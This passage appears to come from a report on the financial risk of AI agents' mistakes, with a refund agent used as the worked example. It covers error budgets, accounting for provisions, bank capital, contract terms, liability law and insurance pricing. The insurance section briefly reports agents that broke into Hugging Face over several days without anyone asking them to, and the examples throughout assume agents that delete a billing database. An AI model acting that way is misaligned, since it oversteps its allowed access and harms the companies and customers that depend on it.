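People can also stay within a budget by changing what counts as a failure. A team that wants to avoid restrictions on its agent could record a wrong refund as a goodwill payment, since both give a customer money that the company did not owe. Someone outside the team should therefore classify at least a sample of the agent's doubtful cases. Thurgood's policy requires reliability work when misclassified errors have hidden a breach, and sends disputes to the chief technology officer.

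The team might also ask for a larger budget. Google lets teams loosen a target that is slowing them down too much, which can be sensible. But if the failures harm customers, the request should go to the leaders who set the risk appetite. The team should also count failures caused by a supplier's model update, because refunds for them cost the company just as much.

Budgets that reset each month suit failures that the company can fix. Suppose an agent has a budget of 25 customers a month whose files it permanently deletes, and the actual number is 20. The agent never exceeds its budget, but after a year 240 customers have lost their files. When losses are permanent, the company needs to either budget for a running total that never resets or remove the agent's ability to delete files.

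Failures with a shared cause can use up a budget before anyone reacts. A faulty update that caused 20,000 wrong refunds in a week would cause about 119 an hour, so a live count would reach the alert level of four within about two minutes. But if the company took two days to discover them, the agent would already have made about 5,700 wrong refunds, at a cost of nearly $230,000. Google limits such damage by giving a new version to a small share of users first. If the refund company had tried the update on 1 per cent of its tasks, the agent would have made only about 200 wrong refunds in the whole week.

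Chen's gate might not detect the faulty update. If each wrong refund were $100 and went to a different customer, each would have a charge of 75, well within that customer's reserve of 500. A single reserve for the whole company would not necessarily help, because the agent handles nearly 20,000 refund tasks in a normal week. Correct and incorrect refunds of the same size would use the same amount of the reserve. To tell them apart, the company still has to check afterwards whether the customers were owed the money.

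## Recording known losses in the accounts

The refund company can put next year's expected loss of $730,000 in its internal budget, where managers may plan for anything they think likely. Its financial statements for investors and lenders follow stricter rules. They describe the company's position on the last day of its financial year, so they generally include a loss only if the event that caused it happened by then. A mistake the agent made in December belongs in that year's accounts even if nobody has noticed it yet, but a mistake it will probably make in January does not.

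Recording a provision (a liability of uncertain cost or timing) lowers the company's reported profit but does not set aside any cash. Deloitte's guide to the American accounting rules, *Loss Contingencies and Commitments*, quotes a warning that such entries "in no way protect the assets available" to pay for damage. A company that wants $3 million on hand after a database deletion has to hold the money, arrange to borrow it or buy insurance.

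### The international rule

Companies in many countries outside the United States follow standards from the International Accounting Standards Board (IASB). The rules on provisions are in the IASB's *International Accounting Standard 37 Provisions, Contingent Liabilities and Contingent Assets*, usually called IAS 37. It has no special rule for AI agents, so their mistakes have to meet the same three conditions as any other loss:

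- The company has a present obligation because of a past event.
- It will more likely than not have to pay.
- It can estimate the amount reliably.

Most future mistakes fail the first condition, which requires the company to have an obligation to someone else that it can't avoid by changing what it does next. A factory that has illegally polluted a river must pay for the clean-up even if it closes tomorrow, but one that will need smoke filters next year has no obligation yet, because it could change how it operates. The refund company could likewise switch its agent off on 1 January, so it has no present obligation for mistakes the agent would make after that date. IAS 37 also rules out provisions for future operating losses in general.

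If the board sets aside $730,000 for the agent's mistakes and tells nobody outside the company, that decision does not create an obligation. But if the company publicly promises $10,000 to any customer who lost money because the agent disclosed their records, it may have a *constructive obligation*. This kind of obligation arises from the expectations a company creates and does not require a legal duty.

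Suppose the agent disclosed ten customers' records before the year end, and each customer has a 20 per cent chance of having lost money. The company probably won't have to pay any particular customer, but the chance that it will have to pay at least one is 1 − 0.8^10, or 89 per cent. IAS 37 applies the probability test to similar obligations as a group, so the company would record their expected value:

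10 customers × 20% × $10,000 = $20,000

If a payment is possible but unlikely, the company describes it in the notes to the accounts as a *contingent liability* and leaves it out of the totals. If the chance is remote, the company can leave out the note too.

In November 2024 the IASB proposed changes to IAS 37 on when an obligation exists, which costs to include and how to discount payments due far in the future. According to the IFRS Foundation (2026), the IASB's parent body, the board was still discussing the proposals on 18 November 2026 and had made only tentative decisions. Companies would record some provisions earlier than they do now. The typical cases in Forvis Mazars' *Targeted improvements to IAS 37* are taxes that depend on passing a revenue threshold and commitments to cut greenhouse gas emissions. In both, the company has already done something that counts towards the eventual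 payment. The changes would probably not help a company that wants to record losses from next year's agent mistakes now, since nothing has yet happened to cause them.

### The American rule

The equivalent rule in the United States, ASC 450-20, requires a company to record a loss if it is probable that, by the date of the accounts, an asset has lost value or the company has incurred a liability, and if the company can reasonably estimate the amount.

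"Probable" has a stricter meaning under the American rule, ASC 450-20, than under IAS 37. The American rule gives no percentage, but Deloitte puts the threshold at 70 per cent or more, compared with anything over 50 per cent under IAS 37. Suppose a customer sues over a disclosure, and the company's lawyers think it has a 60 per cent chance of losing. The company would record a provision under IAS 37 but would only describe the case in its notes under ASC 450-20. Two companies with identical agents and lawsuits could therefore report different profits.

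An example in ASC 450-20 fits agents well. A company with a fleet of vehicles may know fairly accurately how much damage its drivers will cause next year, but it cannot record that damage in advance. Once a driver has hit someone, the company records the uninsured cost if it can estimate it. Similarly, a company that had measured its agent's residual rate of undesired actions perfectly would still have to wait for those actions to happen before recording their cost.

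The American rules used to be looser. According to Jorgensen and Mano, in *FASB Statement No. 5*, companies without insurance could record a regular charge for "self-insurance" until 1975, when the Financial Accounting Standards Board, which writes the American rules, banned it. The refund agent shows what the ban changes. It saves $1.5 million a year, and its wrong refunds and disclosures cost about $130,000. Suppose it deletes the database once in five years, at a cost of $3 million:

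| | Four years without a deletion | Year with the deletion | Five-year total |
|---|---|---|---|
| With a $600,000 yearly charge | $770,000 gain each year | $770,000 gain | $3.85 million gain |
| Under the current rule | $1.37 million gain each year | $1.63 million loss | $3.85 million gain |

The old method makes the agent look equally profitable every year, although the company's real results vary. It also relies on an estimate that managers could raise in good years and lower in bad ones. But under the current rule, the agent looks $600,000 a year more profitable than its long-run average until the deletion happens. A manager whose bonus depends on reported profit might cut the $25,000 spent on approving database operations, since it would appear to have no benefit. The company can correct for this in its internal accounts, but not in its published ones, by charging the agent's department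 $600,000 a year for the risk.

### Where accountants do use a failure rate

Several accounting rules allow a company to multiply a failure rate by an average cost and record the result, but only after an event such as a sale or an accident.

For a product warranty, that event is the sale. If a manufacturer sells 10,000 kettles, expects 3 per cent to fail under warranty and pays $30 for each repair, it records $9,000 before any kettle has broken, because it has already promised the repairs and cannot withdraw the promise. American companies do much the same. 415 Group's *How to report contingent liabilities in your company's financial statements* advises them to estimate the cost from past claims.

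An agent's failures resemble warranty claims if a company has sold the agent's work with a guarantee. Suppose a tax firm's agent has prepared 5,000 returns, and the firm has promised to pay any penalties caused by the agent's errors. The firm could probably record a provision for the errors it expects to find in those returns, but not for errors in returns the agent will prepare next year. The refund company uses its agent on its own behalf and has sold no such guarantee.

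Refund liabilities work similarly. Under IFRS 15, the international standard on revenue, a company records one when it has received money it expects to give back. A shop that sells 1,000 coats at $100 and expects customers to return 50 would record $95,000 in revenue and a $5,000 refund liability. A developer that charges $1 per task and returns the fee when its agent fails could record expected refunds on the tasks it has already charged for. If a failed task also destroyed a customer's files, any compensation beyond the fee would fall under the rules for provisions. The refund company may have a refund liability for the refunds it owes on returned goods, but that liability does not cover its agent's errors in making refunds.

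Lenders come closest to recording future losses. Under IFRS 9, the international standard on financial instruments, a bank records an expected loss on a loan as soon as it makes the loan. At first the bank counts only losses from defaults that could happen in the next 12 months. For $1 million of loans with a 2 per cent chance of default in that period and a 60 per cent loss on each default, the first entry would be about $12,000. If the risk of default rises significantly, the bank counts losses from defaults that could happen over the rest of the loan's life. Under the American standard, CECL (current expected credit losses), it counts losses over the whole life of the loan from the start.

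The bank multiplies a frequency by a severity, as a company would for an agent. But the bank already owns the loans, and they are worth less than their face value because some borrowers will not repay. An agent's future mistakes do not usually reduce the value of anything the company owns today, except perhaps the agent itself. Suppose the company spent $2 million building the agent and recorded that sum as an asset. Under IAS 37, an expectation of operating losses is a sign that an asset may have lost value. If database deletions were common enough to cancel out the agent's savings, the company should check whether the agent is still worth the recorded amount.

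An agent's unnoticed mistakes most closely resemble the losses that insurers call *incurred but not reported*, for which they keep a reserve. If a driver crashes on 30 December and claims in March, the insurer owes the money in December, before it knows about the crash. It estimates such claims from how long past customers took to report theirs. American accounting rules apply the same idea to claims against other kinds of company, provided the loss is probable and the company can estimate it.

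Even insurers are not allowed to record losses from accidents that have not yet happened. Some argued that they could predict hurricanes from past records well enough to set prices, so they should be allowed to build up a reserve for the next one. According to Deloitte, the American rules do not allow this because insurers cannot reasonably estimate the losses over the short life of a policy, and because no loss exists until the hurricane arrives. The refund company would face the same two objections if it tried to record a loss from a future database deletion.

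A company can also record a future loss if it has signed a contract that it expects to lose money on. Suppose the refund company has agreed to process 1,000,000 refunds for another retailer at 60 cents each. Running the agent costs 10 cents per task and the expected loss from its failures is 73 cents, so the company expects to lose 23 cents per task, or $230,000 in total. It could cancel the contract for $150,000. IAS 37 calls this an *onerous contract* and limits the provision to the smaller of the loss from fulfilling the contract and the cost of cancelling it. The company would therefore record $150,000, if its auditors accepted the expected failures as a cost of the contract. In the United States it would generally record nothing, because companies there need a specific rule to record a loss on such a contract.

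### The refund company at its year end

Suppose the company closes its books on 31 December. The agent probably made its usual 167 or so wrong refunds that month. If staff and customers tend to report about a tenth of a month's mistakes before the month ends, about 150 are still unreported. Suppose, for simplicity, that all 150 were underpayments, averaging $40 each. The company then has a liability of about $6,000. Under IAS 37, it has this liability even if it hasn't yet identified the customers it owes.

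Perhaps only 60 of the 150 customers will ever complain, so the company might want to record $2,400 instead of $6,000. American rules would not allow this if its refund terms or the law oblige it to pay all 150. In an example from Deloitte, a company has failed to collect sales tax for 15 years and doubts that the authorities will ever find out, but it must still record everything it legally owes. Depending on the terms of sale, an accountant might class the $6,000 as a refund liability or an ordinary debt instead of a provision.

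If the 150 mistakes were overpayments, the company would owe nothing and would not need a provision. The money would already have left its bank account and been recorded as refunds. Under IAS 37, the company could generally count a possible recovery as an asset only once it was virtually certain, and the same test applies to money expected from an insurer. An organisation therefore needs to record whether each mistake was an overpayment or an underpayment, since only an underpayment can leave it owing money.

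The company makes no entry now for the 2,000 wrong refunds it expects next year. They are a cost of running the business, and the company will record them as they happen. It treats a possible deletion next year the same way, even though that risk accounts for $600,000 of the expected yearly loss.

A deletion that has already happened is more complicated, because the $3 million is made up of different kinds of loss. Suppose the agent deletes the billing database on 10 December, and the company sends out wrong bills later that month and rebuilds the database in January:

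| Part of the loss | Amount | Treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Credits owed to customers for wrong bills | $500,000 | Liability on 31 December |
| Invoices the company can no longer collect | $2.1 million | Reduction in the value of its assets on 31 December |
| Rebuilding the database | $400,000 | Cost in January, as staff do the work |

The old year's accounts would show $2.6 million of the loss. The rebuilding cost would fall in the new year because the company has no obligation to anyone else to do the work. If staff discovered in January that the agent had also corrupted some older invoices in December, that loss would belong to the old year too, as long as the company had not yet issued its accounts.

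These entries need the date of each mistake as well as a count. If the log records only when somebody noticed a wrong refund, mistakes made in December but noticed in January would be counted in January, and the company couldn't estimate how many are usually still undiscovered at the end of a month. The company can multiply the residual rate by the number of tasks the agent has already done to help estimate the mistakes it has already made. The same calculation for next year's tasks gives a figure for the budget only.

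### How banks divide expected and unexpected loss

Accounting rules do not specify how much money an organisation needs in reserve for a bad year. Banks have separate rules for this, because a bank that runs out of money can lose its depositors' savings. Regulators require banks to hold *capital*, money from shareholders and past profits that can absorb losses before depositors suffer. Part of it covers *operational risk*, the risk of loss from failed processes, people or systems, or from outside events. The risk of an agent issuing a wrong refund would fit this definition.

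In principle, a bank covers its expected loss through its prices and reserves, as an ordinary cost of business, and uses capital for the unexpected loss. The Basel Committee's *Advanced Measurement Approaches* (2019) preserves the later text of the rules in Basel II, an international agreement on bank capital from 2004. Under these rules, a bank could use its own model to estimate its losses, but had to hold capital for expected and unexpected loss together. It could leave out the expected loss only if it satisfied its supervisor that it had already measured and accounted for that loss. The total had to cover losses in 99.9 per cent of years.

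This condition conflicted with the accounting rules. The Basel Committee's *The treatment of expected losses by banks using the AMA* (2005) noted that many countries severely limited reserves for future operational losses. A bank could cover losses with something other than provisions or capital only if they were highly predictable and reasonably stable. It could not count a reserve for an exceptional loss that had already happened, because such losses were not part of the expected loss.

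The Federal Reserve and other US agencies also had doubts at first. They thought that reserves for expected operational losses would probably break US accounting rules, and that a budget might not be an adequate substitute for capital. They later accepted that some reserves and business practices could qualify as substitutes, but on the evidence they had, losses seemed predictable enough only in securities processing and credit card fraud.

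The rule they adopted is in *Risk-Weighted Assets*, in the eCFR, the online edition of US federal regulations. It lets a bank subtract *eligible operational risk offsets* from its capital requirement. These are amounts the bank generates through its business practices to absorb highly predictable and reasonably stable losses, and they can't exceed the expected operational loss. They can include reserves that follow US accounting rules, and must be available with a high degree of certainty over the coming year.

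Suppose the refund company were a bank under this rule. In 99.9 per cent of years it would have at most three deletions, so its capital requirement before any offset would be:

3 × $3 million + $130,000 = $9.13 million

The company's expected loss is $730,000, but it could not subtract all of that from its required capital. The $80,000 for wrong refunds might qualify, because it hardly changes from year to year. The cost of disclosures varies more, so a supervisor might refuse it. The $600,000 for deletions would clearly not qualify, so it would remain part of the required capital, which would still be at least $9 million.

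Even the offset for wrong refunds would be hard to justify for a new agent. Banks using their own models needed at least five years of internal loss data, or three when they first adopted the method. If the agent's supplier replaced the model every three months, five years of data would cover 20 models. The American definition of operational loss also leaves out forgone revenue and the cost of new controls, so the $115,000 in savings the company lost while its agent was stopped for a four-week investigation would probably not count.

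Regulators have been moving away from these models. The Basel Committee's current approach, in force internationally since January 2023, replaces them with a standard formula based on a bank's income and, in many countries, its past losses. The formula does not separate expected from unexpected loss, so a bank gets no credit for budgeting for routine losses. In March 2026, US agencies proposed abolishing the approach that contains the American definition of eligible offsets, though the definition was still in the regulations in August. The largest US banks currently calculate their requirements with both their own models and a standard method, and follow whichever result is stricter (Holland & Knight, 2026). Under the proposal, they would use a single set of standardised calculations, according to the law firm Orrick (2026).

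The refund company can use the banks' test of predictability when it plans its cash, although it has no capital requirement. A yearly budget works for wrong refunds and disclosures, but a $600,000 budget line for deletions would go unspent in most years and fall $2.4 million short in a year with one $3 million deletion. Saving $600,000 a year would take five years to cover a deletion, which could happen in the agent's first week.

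## Dividing the losses between developer, deployer and customer

The refund company may be able to recover part of the cost of a $3 million deletion. Suppose it rents its agent from a vendor for 10 cents per task, or $100,000 a year, and the vendor pays $40,000 of that to the developer of the underlying model. When the agent deletes the billing database, the company bears the loss first. It can usually recover money from the vendor only if the vendor broke the contract or was careless, and the same limits apply to the vendor's claims against the developer.

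A customer of the company whose records the agent disclosed has no contract with the vendor or the developer, so the company is the obvious party to claim from. Customers who never find out about the disclosure, or cannot prove their loss, bear it themselves.

### How contract terms move the loss

An *exclusion of consequential damages* bars claims for losses that follow indirectly from a failure, such as lost business. Lawyers often disagree about which losses are indirect. In the refund company's case, the exclusion could bar claims for the $2.1 million in uncollectable invoices and the $500,000 in customer credits, leaving only the $400,000 cost of rebuilding the database recoverable.

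A *liability cap* then limits what remains, often to the fees paid over the previous 12 months. The company could recover at most $100,000 from the vendor. If the developer's contract has the same kind of cap, the vendor could recover at most $40,000 of that:

| Party | Share of a $3 million deletion |
|---|---|
| Refund company | $2.9 million |
| Vendor | $60,000 |
| Developer | $40,000 |

With one deletion every five years, the vendor's $100,000 is worth about $20,000 a year. That reduces the company's expected loss from $730,000 to $710,000, but only if the company can show that the vendor broke the contract. If the vendor supplies the agent "as is", with no promise about how it will perform, the company may recover nothing. A cap based on fees is a poor fit for agents because the fee reflects the cost of running the agent and has little to do with the value of the systems it can damage.

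An *indemnity* is a promise to cover another party's losses from a particular kind of claim, usually one made by an outsider. If the vendor indemnified the company against claims over disclosed records, and ten customers a year claimed $15,000 each, the vendor would pay $150,000 on a contract worth $100,000. It would have to charge more, cap the indemnity or refuse to give one. The company may also have agreed to indemnify the vendor against claims arising from the company's use of the agent, in which case the company may end up paying a customer who sues the vendor.

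A *performance guarantee* pays out when a measured result is worse than promised. Suppose the vendor promises that the agent will make at most 2,000 wrong refunds a year and agrees to pay $40 for each one above that. If the agent makes 2,600, the vendor owes $24,000. The contract also has to specify who counts the wrong refunds, because a vendor that waits for complaints will find fewer than a company that checks every refund against its record of returned goods.

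*Service credits* are discounts on future bills. A 10 per cent credit for a bad month would be worth $833 to the company. That may be enough to make the vendor fix small faults, but some contracts make credits the customer's only remedy. Under such a contract, the company would receive only $833 for the month in which it lost its database.

### Setting money aside before the job starts

Contract terms generally leave the injured party to argue for payment afterwards. In *Quantifying Trust*, Hua, Peng and colleagues (2026) propose the Agentic Risk Standard, a set of rules for paying for agents' work that sets aside some of the money beforehand. They note that in most current deployments, the user pays upfront and bears the remaining risk. Some of them work for companies that build systems for transactions between agents, and so have an interest in the standard being adopted.

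In some jobs, such as writing a report, the user risks only the fee. The standard puts that fee in *escrow*, where a third party holds it until an evaluator has checked the work. If the work meets the agreed terms, the provider receives the fee. Otherwise the user gets it back.

Escrow is not enough when an agent needs the user's own money before anyone can check the result. For these jobs, the standard adds an *underwriter*, who agrees to cover losses in return for a premium and can require the provider to post *collateral*, money the provider forfeits if the job fails. In Hua and colleagues' example, a user wants to change 10 US dollars into Canadian dollars. The fee is $2, the premium is 20 cents and the collateral is $1. If the agent fails in a way the policy covers, the user gets the fee back and can claim:

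payout = the smaller of the loss and the coverage limit

If the limit is $10 and the agent loses all of it, the user pays only the 20-cent premium, the provider's collateral covers $1, and the underwriter pays the other $9. If the agent lost $30 on a bet, the user would bear the $20 above the limit as well as the premium. A user who declines the cover, or whose provider refuses to post collateral, can go ahead only after a human has signed to accept the full risk.

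At these prices, the underwriter breaks even if about 2.2 per cent of such jobs fail and lose everything, since 0.022 × $9 is about 20 cents. It therefore needs a good estimate of the failure rate before it can set a premium, and Hua and colleagues see getting that estimate as the main obstacle to their proposal. Lichtenberg (2026), in *What do you do when your AI agent hallucinates with your money?*, quotes Hua as saying that "probability is not a guarantee", but the guarantee still depends on how accurately the underwriter estimates that probability.

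Hua and colleagues tested the standard in a simulation of 5,000 jobs with an assumed average failure rate of 15 per cent. The underwriter set its prices as follows:

premium = estimated failure probability × (amount at risk − collateral) × (1 + loading)

The loading is a markup for costs and profit. Simulated users bought cover if they expected to lose more than the premium. With no loading, they bought it for 45 per cent of jobs and their average loss fell by 61 per cent, but the underwriter became insolvent. A 10 per cent loading was enough to keep it solvent. With a 100 per cent loading, users covered only 13 per cent of jobs, and their losses fell by 24 per cent.

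These figures leave out the premiums that users paid. With no loading and accurate estimates, premiums roughly equal the underwriter's own payouts in the long run, so for that part of the loss users exchange an occasional large cost for a regular small one. The collateral does save users money, but at the provider's expense. Failures also became 12 to 23 per cent less common, depending on the loading, but this was because some providers refused to post collateral and their jobs were cancelled, not because the agents became more reliable.

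The simulation also counts users as fully paid after the underwriter has run out of money. In one run, the underwriter recognised none of the risky jobs, and cover was so cheap that users bought it for 82 per cent of jobs. The underwriter finished 67,483 in debt, long after a real one would have stopped paying.

The standard works best when everyone knows how much money is at stake, as in a currency exchange. It would be harder to use for the refund company's database, because the company has never priced it with much confidence. A vendor that earns $100,000 a year from the contract is also unlikely to post anything close to $3 million in collateral.

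### What the parties cannot shift

Lichtenberg imagines an agent that loses a user's $10,000 on an unauthorised bet, and writes that "nobody has to" repay it at present. That may be true under many contracts, but it is too strong as a general claim about AI, because courts and legislatures have already ruled out some ways of avoiding payment.

In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims case, British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal held the airline liable for wrong information its chatbot gave a customer. Jake Moffatt was booking flights after a grandmother's death, and the chatbot said customers could apply for a reduced bereavement fare within 90 days of buying a ticket. But Air Canada did not accept applications after travel, as a web page linked from the chatbot's answer explained. The airline argued that it was not liable for what its chatbot said. The tribunal called this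 "a remarkable submission" because the chatbot was part of the airline's own website, and it saw no reason why customers should have to check one part of the site against another. It ordered Air Canada to pay C$812.02, including C$650.88 in damages.

The decision leaves open whether an airline could avoid such a loss through its terms. Air Canada tried to rely on its conditions of carriage, but that defence failed because the airline never gave the tribunal a copy of the relevant part. A small-claims decision also does not bind other courts. Still, if the refund agent promises a customer money that the company's policy does not allow, the company should probably expect to pay, even if the correct policy is elsewhere on its website.

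California has ruled out a similar argument by statute. *AB 316*, in force since January 2026 according to the law firm Baker Botts, added *Civil Code section 1714.46*. A defendant who "developed, modified, or used" an AI system can no longer argue that the system caused the harm autonomously. This applies to the developer, the vendor and the refund company, but it does not make any of them automatically liable. Each can still argue that it did not cause the harm, that it could not have foreseen it, or that someone else was partly at fault.

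A company that budgets for undesired actions could find it hard to argue that they were unforeseeable. *AB 316 (Krell)* (2025), the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis of an earlier version of the bill, notes that autonomous systems can behave in ways that developers and deployers do not foresee. The refund company would struggle to say this about disclosures, because it has written down that it expects ten a year. If the known risk were to people's lives, the same document could support a claim for punitive damages. But the budget could also help the company's defence by showing that it had paid for every precaution that cost less than the harm it would prevent.

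The European Parliament and Council's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), usually called the Product Liability Directive, goes further for some kinds of harm. It makes manufacturers liable for defective products even if they were not careless, and bars them from limiting or excluding this liability to the injured person by contract. According to Legal 500's *Your Software Is About To Become A "Product"* (2026), software counts as a product however it is delivered, and providers of AI systems count as manufacturers. A manufacturer's liability is not reduced when a hacker exploits a weakness in the product, which should matter for prompt injection.

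A deploying company can become a manufacturer too if it substantially modifies a product outside the original maker's control. Computer Weekly's *Produkthaftung und KI* suggests that training an AI system on the company's own data could count as such a modification. A company that fine-tunes its agent to reduce wrong refunds might therefore take on liability that would otherwise stay with the developer.

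But under the Directive, only natural persons can claim, and only for injury (including medically recognised psychological harm) or for damage to property or data that they do not use exclusively for work. Probably none of the refund agent's three classes of failure would normally qualify. A wrong refund is a purely financial loss, a disclosure does not destroy or corrupt the customer's data, and the billing database belongs to a business. An agent that wiped a customer's family photographs would be a much clearer case. The European Commission proposed a separate directive on AI liability but withdrew it in late 2025 (Micallef Grimaud, 2026, *The EU's Approach To AI Liability*), so national law governs most losses that the Directive does not cover.

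The new rules apply to products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026. Agents already on the market by then stay under the 1985 rules. Member states have until the same date to adopt the new rules, and many will probably miss it. Eversheds Sutherland's *Same Rules; Different Routes* (2026), written about two months before the deadline, counts two countries that had finished (Hungary and Croatia), 12 that had started and 13 with no significant progress. Germany published its law on 27 October, according to A&O Shearman's *New Product Liability Act Promulgated* (2026). Ireland's government said it would meet the deadline but had not published a draft by 4 December, according to Matheson's *The New EU Product Liability Directive* (2026).

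### Who can prevent the loss most cheaply

The law leaves businesses fairly free to divide losses among themselves, so they need a principle for doing so. The legal scholar Guido Calabresi argued that a loss should generally fall on whoever can avoid it most cheaply. That party then has a reason to spend money on prevention, and the others do not waste money on less effective measures.

For some failures, it is easy to identify who can prevent them at the lowest cost. Only the developer can test a model update before it reaches every customer, and only the refund company can decide whether its agent needs write access to the billing database or check that its backups work. But a deletion usually requires both a model that issues the wrong command and a system that lets the command do lasting damage.

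Suppose that good backups cost the company $20,000 a year and reduce the cost of a deletion from $3 million to $300,000. The developer can halve the number of deletions by spending $5 million a year on training, which comes to $5,000 for each of its 1,000 similar customers. If each party looks only at its own costs, and leaving the vendor aside, the yearly totals per customer are:

| Who bears the loss | Precautions taken | Deletions plus prevention |
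|---|---|---|
| Company | Backups | $80,000 |
| Developer | Better training | $305,000 |
| Half each | Both | $55,000 |

If the law or the contract had to place the whole loss on one party, it should be the company, because backups leave a much lower total cost, even though training prevents more loss per dollar. But the cheapest result requires both precautions. Splitting the loss leads to both here, although it also weakens each party's incentive. Under an equal split, the developer would refuse to spend $20,000 to prevent $30,000 of losses, because it would save only $15,000.

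In theory, the company could bear the whole loss and pay the developer for a better model. With backups in place, halving the number of deletions is worth $30,000 a year to the company and costs the developer only $5,000. But the company cannot tell whether the new model is more reliable, because it expects one deletion every five years with the old model and one every ten with the new one. The developer could tell within a year, because deletions across all its customers would fall from about 200 to 100, provided that customers report them. Publishing that count would make it easier for customers to pay for reliability.

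Alternatively, the developer could agree to pay for deletions only if the company had kept tested backups. The company would then keep backups to preserve its cover, and the developer would pay for the training because it would bear all the remaining losses. Few developers are likely to offer this while they can cap their liability at a year's fees.

### When full compensation reduces care

Shifting a loss to someone else also shifts the reason to prevent it. The company without good backups spends $25,000 a year on having an engineer approve database operations. We assumed earlier that these approvals halve the number of deletions, which avoids $300,000 in expected losses. If the vendor promised to compensate the company in full for every deletion, the company would save no money by paying for the approvals.

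A company that looks only at its own costs will take a precaution if:

cost of the precaution < share of the loss it still bears × expected loss avoided

The company has a financial reason to keep the approvals only if it bears more than 8.3 per cent of the loss, or $250,000 of each $3 million deletion. If it bears less, it would save money by dropping them, and the vendor's expected payments would then double from $300,000 to $600,000 a year. If the vendor spread the extra $300,000 over 1,000 customers, each would pay only $300 more, so the company would still come out ahead. But if every customer dropped its approvals, each would pay $300,000 more to save $25,000 on approvals.

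Compensation rarely quite covers the whole loss, so the company still has some reason to be careful. If it stops its agent for a four-week investigation, for example, it loses $115,000 in savings that the vendor might not pay for. But the approvals prevent only one deletion every ten years, so avoiding that loss is worth $11,500 a year, less than half of what the approvals cost.

Hua and colleagues' simulation leaves out the possibility that users might become less careful once they have cover. Each job has the same chance of failure with or without cover, so the 61 per cent fall in losses depends on covered users writing their instructions just as carefully and checking the agent's work just as often. If they do not, an evaluator would have to decide whether a failed job was the agent's mistake or the result of a vague instruction. The simulation also leaves out the possibility that the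 collateral could give providers more reason to make their agents reliable.

The vendor could agree to compensate the company only if an engineer had approved each operation, and check the company's logs for the approvals. But the logs would not show whether the engineer had read the request, so an engineer who approved everything would satisfy the condition. Making the company pay the first $300,000 of the loss from each deletion would give it a reason to care whether the approvals worked.

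## Insuring the rare and large losses

The refund company loses about $80,000 a year to wrong refunds, and in most years the total is within several thousand dollars of that. An insurer covering this loss would have to charge $80,000 plus its own costs and profit, and somebody would have to process 2,000 claims of $40 each. The company would pay well over $80,000 a year to get about $80,000 back. It does better to cover the loss itself as a running cost.

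Deletions of the billing database are a better candidate for insurance. They cost the company at least $3 million in about one year out of five and nothing in the others, and $3 million is twice what the agent saves in a year. An insurer with many such customers would pay for some deletions every year and could spread the cost across all its customers. The company would still pay more in premiums than it got back on average, so the insurance is worth buying only if a sudden $3 million loss would do extra harm, for instance by forcing the company to borrow on bad terms or close. A large bank could cover the loss itself and would not need the insurance.

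Disclosures fall in between. The company expects about ten a year, costing $50,000 in total, so it could pay the first $100,000 of each year's losses itself and insure only against losses above that.

### Whether a documented failure rate rules out cover

Leung, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk*, list six conditions that make a risk insurable, including that losses occur by chance and that nobody causes them on purpose. Insurance law has similar rules. Under the known-loss rule, a company cannot buy cover for a loss it already knows about, such as a database that its agent deleted yesterday. Liability policies, which pay for harm to others, also usually exclude harm that the policyholder expected or intended.

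When a company budgets for undesired actions, writing down that it expects ten disclosures next year does not in itself break either rule, because knowing a rate is different from knowing that a particular loss will occur. A delivery company with 1,000 vans can forecast its crashes fairly accurately and still insure them, because it does not know which vans will crash, when, or how badly. The refund company knows even less about deletions. It estimates an 18 per cent chance of at least one next year, and that estimate could be wrong by a factor of ten.

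This argument is weaker for common failures. At ten disclosures a year, the chance of at least one is above 99.99 per cent. Some American courts apply the known-loss rule if the loss had already happened or was practically certain, while others apply it if the buyer knew that a loss was substantially likely. Under either test, an insurer could argue that the company knew some disclosures would happen. A deductible, the part of a loss that the policyholder bears before the insurer pays, avoids most of this dispute. If the company bears the first $100,000 of disclosure losses each year, the insurer covers only losses beyond those the company expected.

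A record of a specific fault puts the company's cover at greater risk than a record of a failure rate. Suppose an engineer reports that the agent tries to delete the billing database whenever the disk is nearly full, and the company buys insurance without fixing the fault. The company would then know the cause of its next loss and roughly when to expect it, so the insurer would have a good reason to refuse the claim. Hiding the report would not help, because an insurer can often refuse to pay if the buyer withheld facts that would have changed the price. For the same reason, the company should disclose the measured failure rate when it applies for insurance.

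Agents also raise a question about intent, because some appear to cause harm deliberately. The agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 worked towards the break-in for days, although nobody at OpenAI had asked them to. *When AI Goes Rogue* (2026), by the British law firm Stewarts, notes that courts have many rules on whose conduct counts as a company's own, but that it is unclear whether anyone will try to extend them to agents. Stewarts thinks policyholders should start from the position that an agent's act is not the company's intentional wrongdoing, because intent is a state of a human mind. That seems reasonable where nobody foresaw the attack. The insurer's case would be stronger if staff had told the agent to get results by any means.

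### Pricing a year of deletions

Xu and colleagues propose a formula for the premium, P:

P = (1 + θ) × E[L] + λ × CVaR₉₅(L)

L is the loss the insurer pays after the deductible and any limit, and E[L] is the average, or expected, insured loss. θ is the loading for the insurer's costs and profit. CVaR₉₅(L) is the average payment in the worst 5 per cent of cases, and λ is what the insurer charges for each dollar of it. (This λ is not the deletion rate, which the earlier Poisson formula also called λ.) Xu and colleagues price single tasks, but the formula works equally well for a year.

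Suppose the refund company wants cover for deletions with a deductible of $0.5 million and an annual limit of $2 million. After one deletion, the loss above the deductible is $2.5 million, and the limit reduces the payment to $2 million. A second deletion in the same year adds nothing. The insurer therefore pays $2 million in every year with a deletion:

E[L] = 0.1813 × $2 million ≈ $363,000

Because deletions occur in more than 5 per cent of years, the worst 5 per cent all cost the insurer $2 million, and that is the CVaR. With θ at 0.2 and λ at 0.1, the premium is:

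P = $435,000 + $200,000 = $635,000

The premium exceeds the expected payment by about $270,000. About $70,000 of this covers the insurer's costs and profit. The other $200,000 pays for capital, because the insurer must be able to find $2 million at any time for a policy that brought in $635,000. In return, the company gets a smaller loss in its bad years:

| Deletions in the year | Chance | Cost without insurance | Cost with insurance, including premium |
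|---|---|---|---|
| None | 82% | $0 | $635,000 |
| One | 16% | $3 million | $1.635 million |
| Two | 1.6% | $6 million | $4.635 million |
| Long-run average | | $600,000 | About $870,000 |

Counting the agent's $1.5 million in savings and the $130,000 cost of its other failures, one deletion in a year would leave the company $1.63 million worse off without insurance and $265,000 worse off with it. Two deletions in a year would still be very expensive, because the policy's limit means the insurer would pay nothing for the second.

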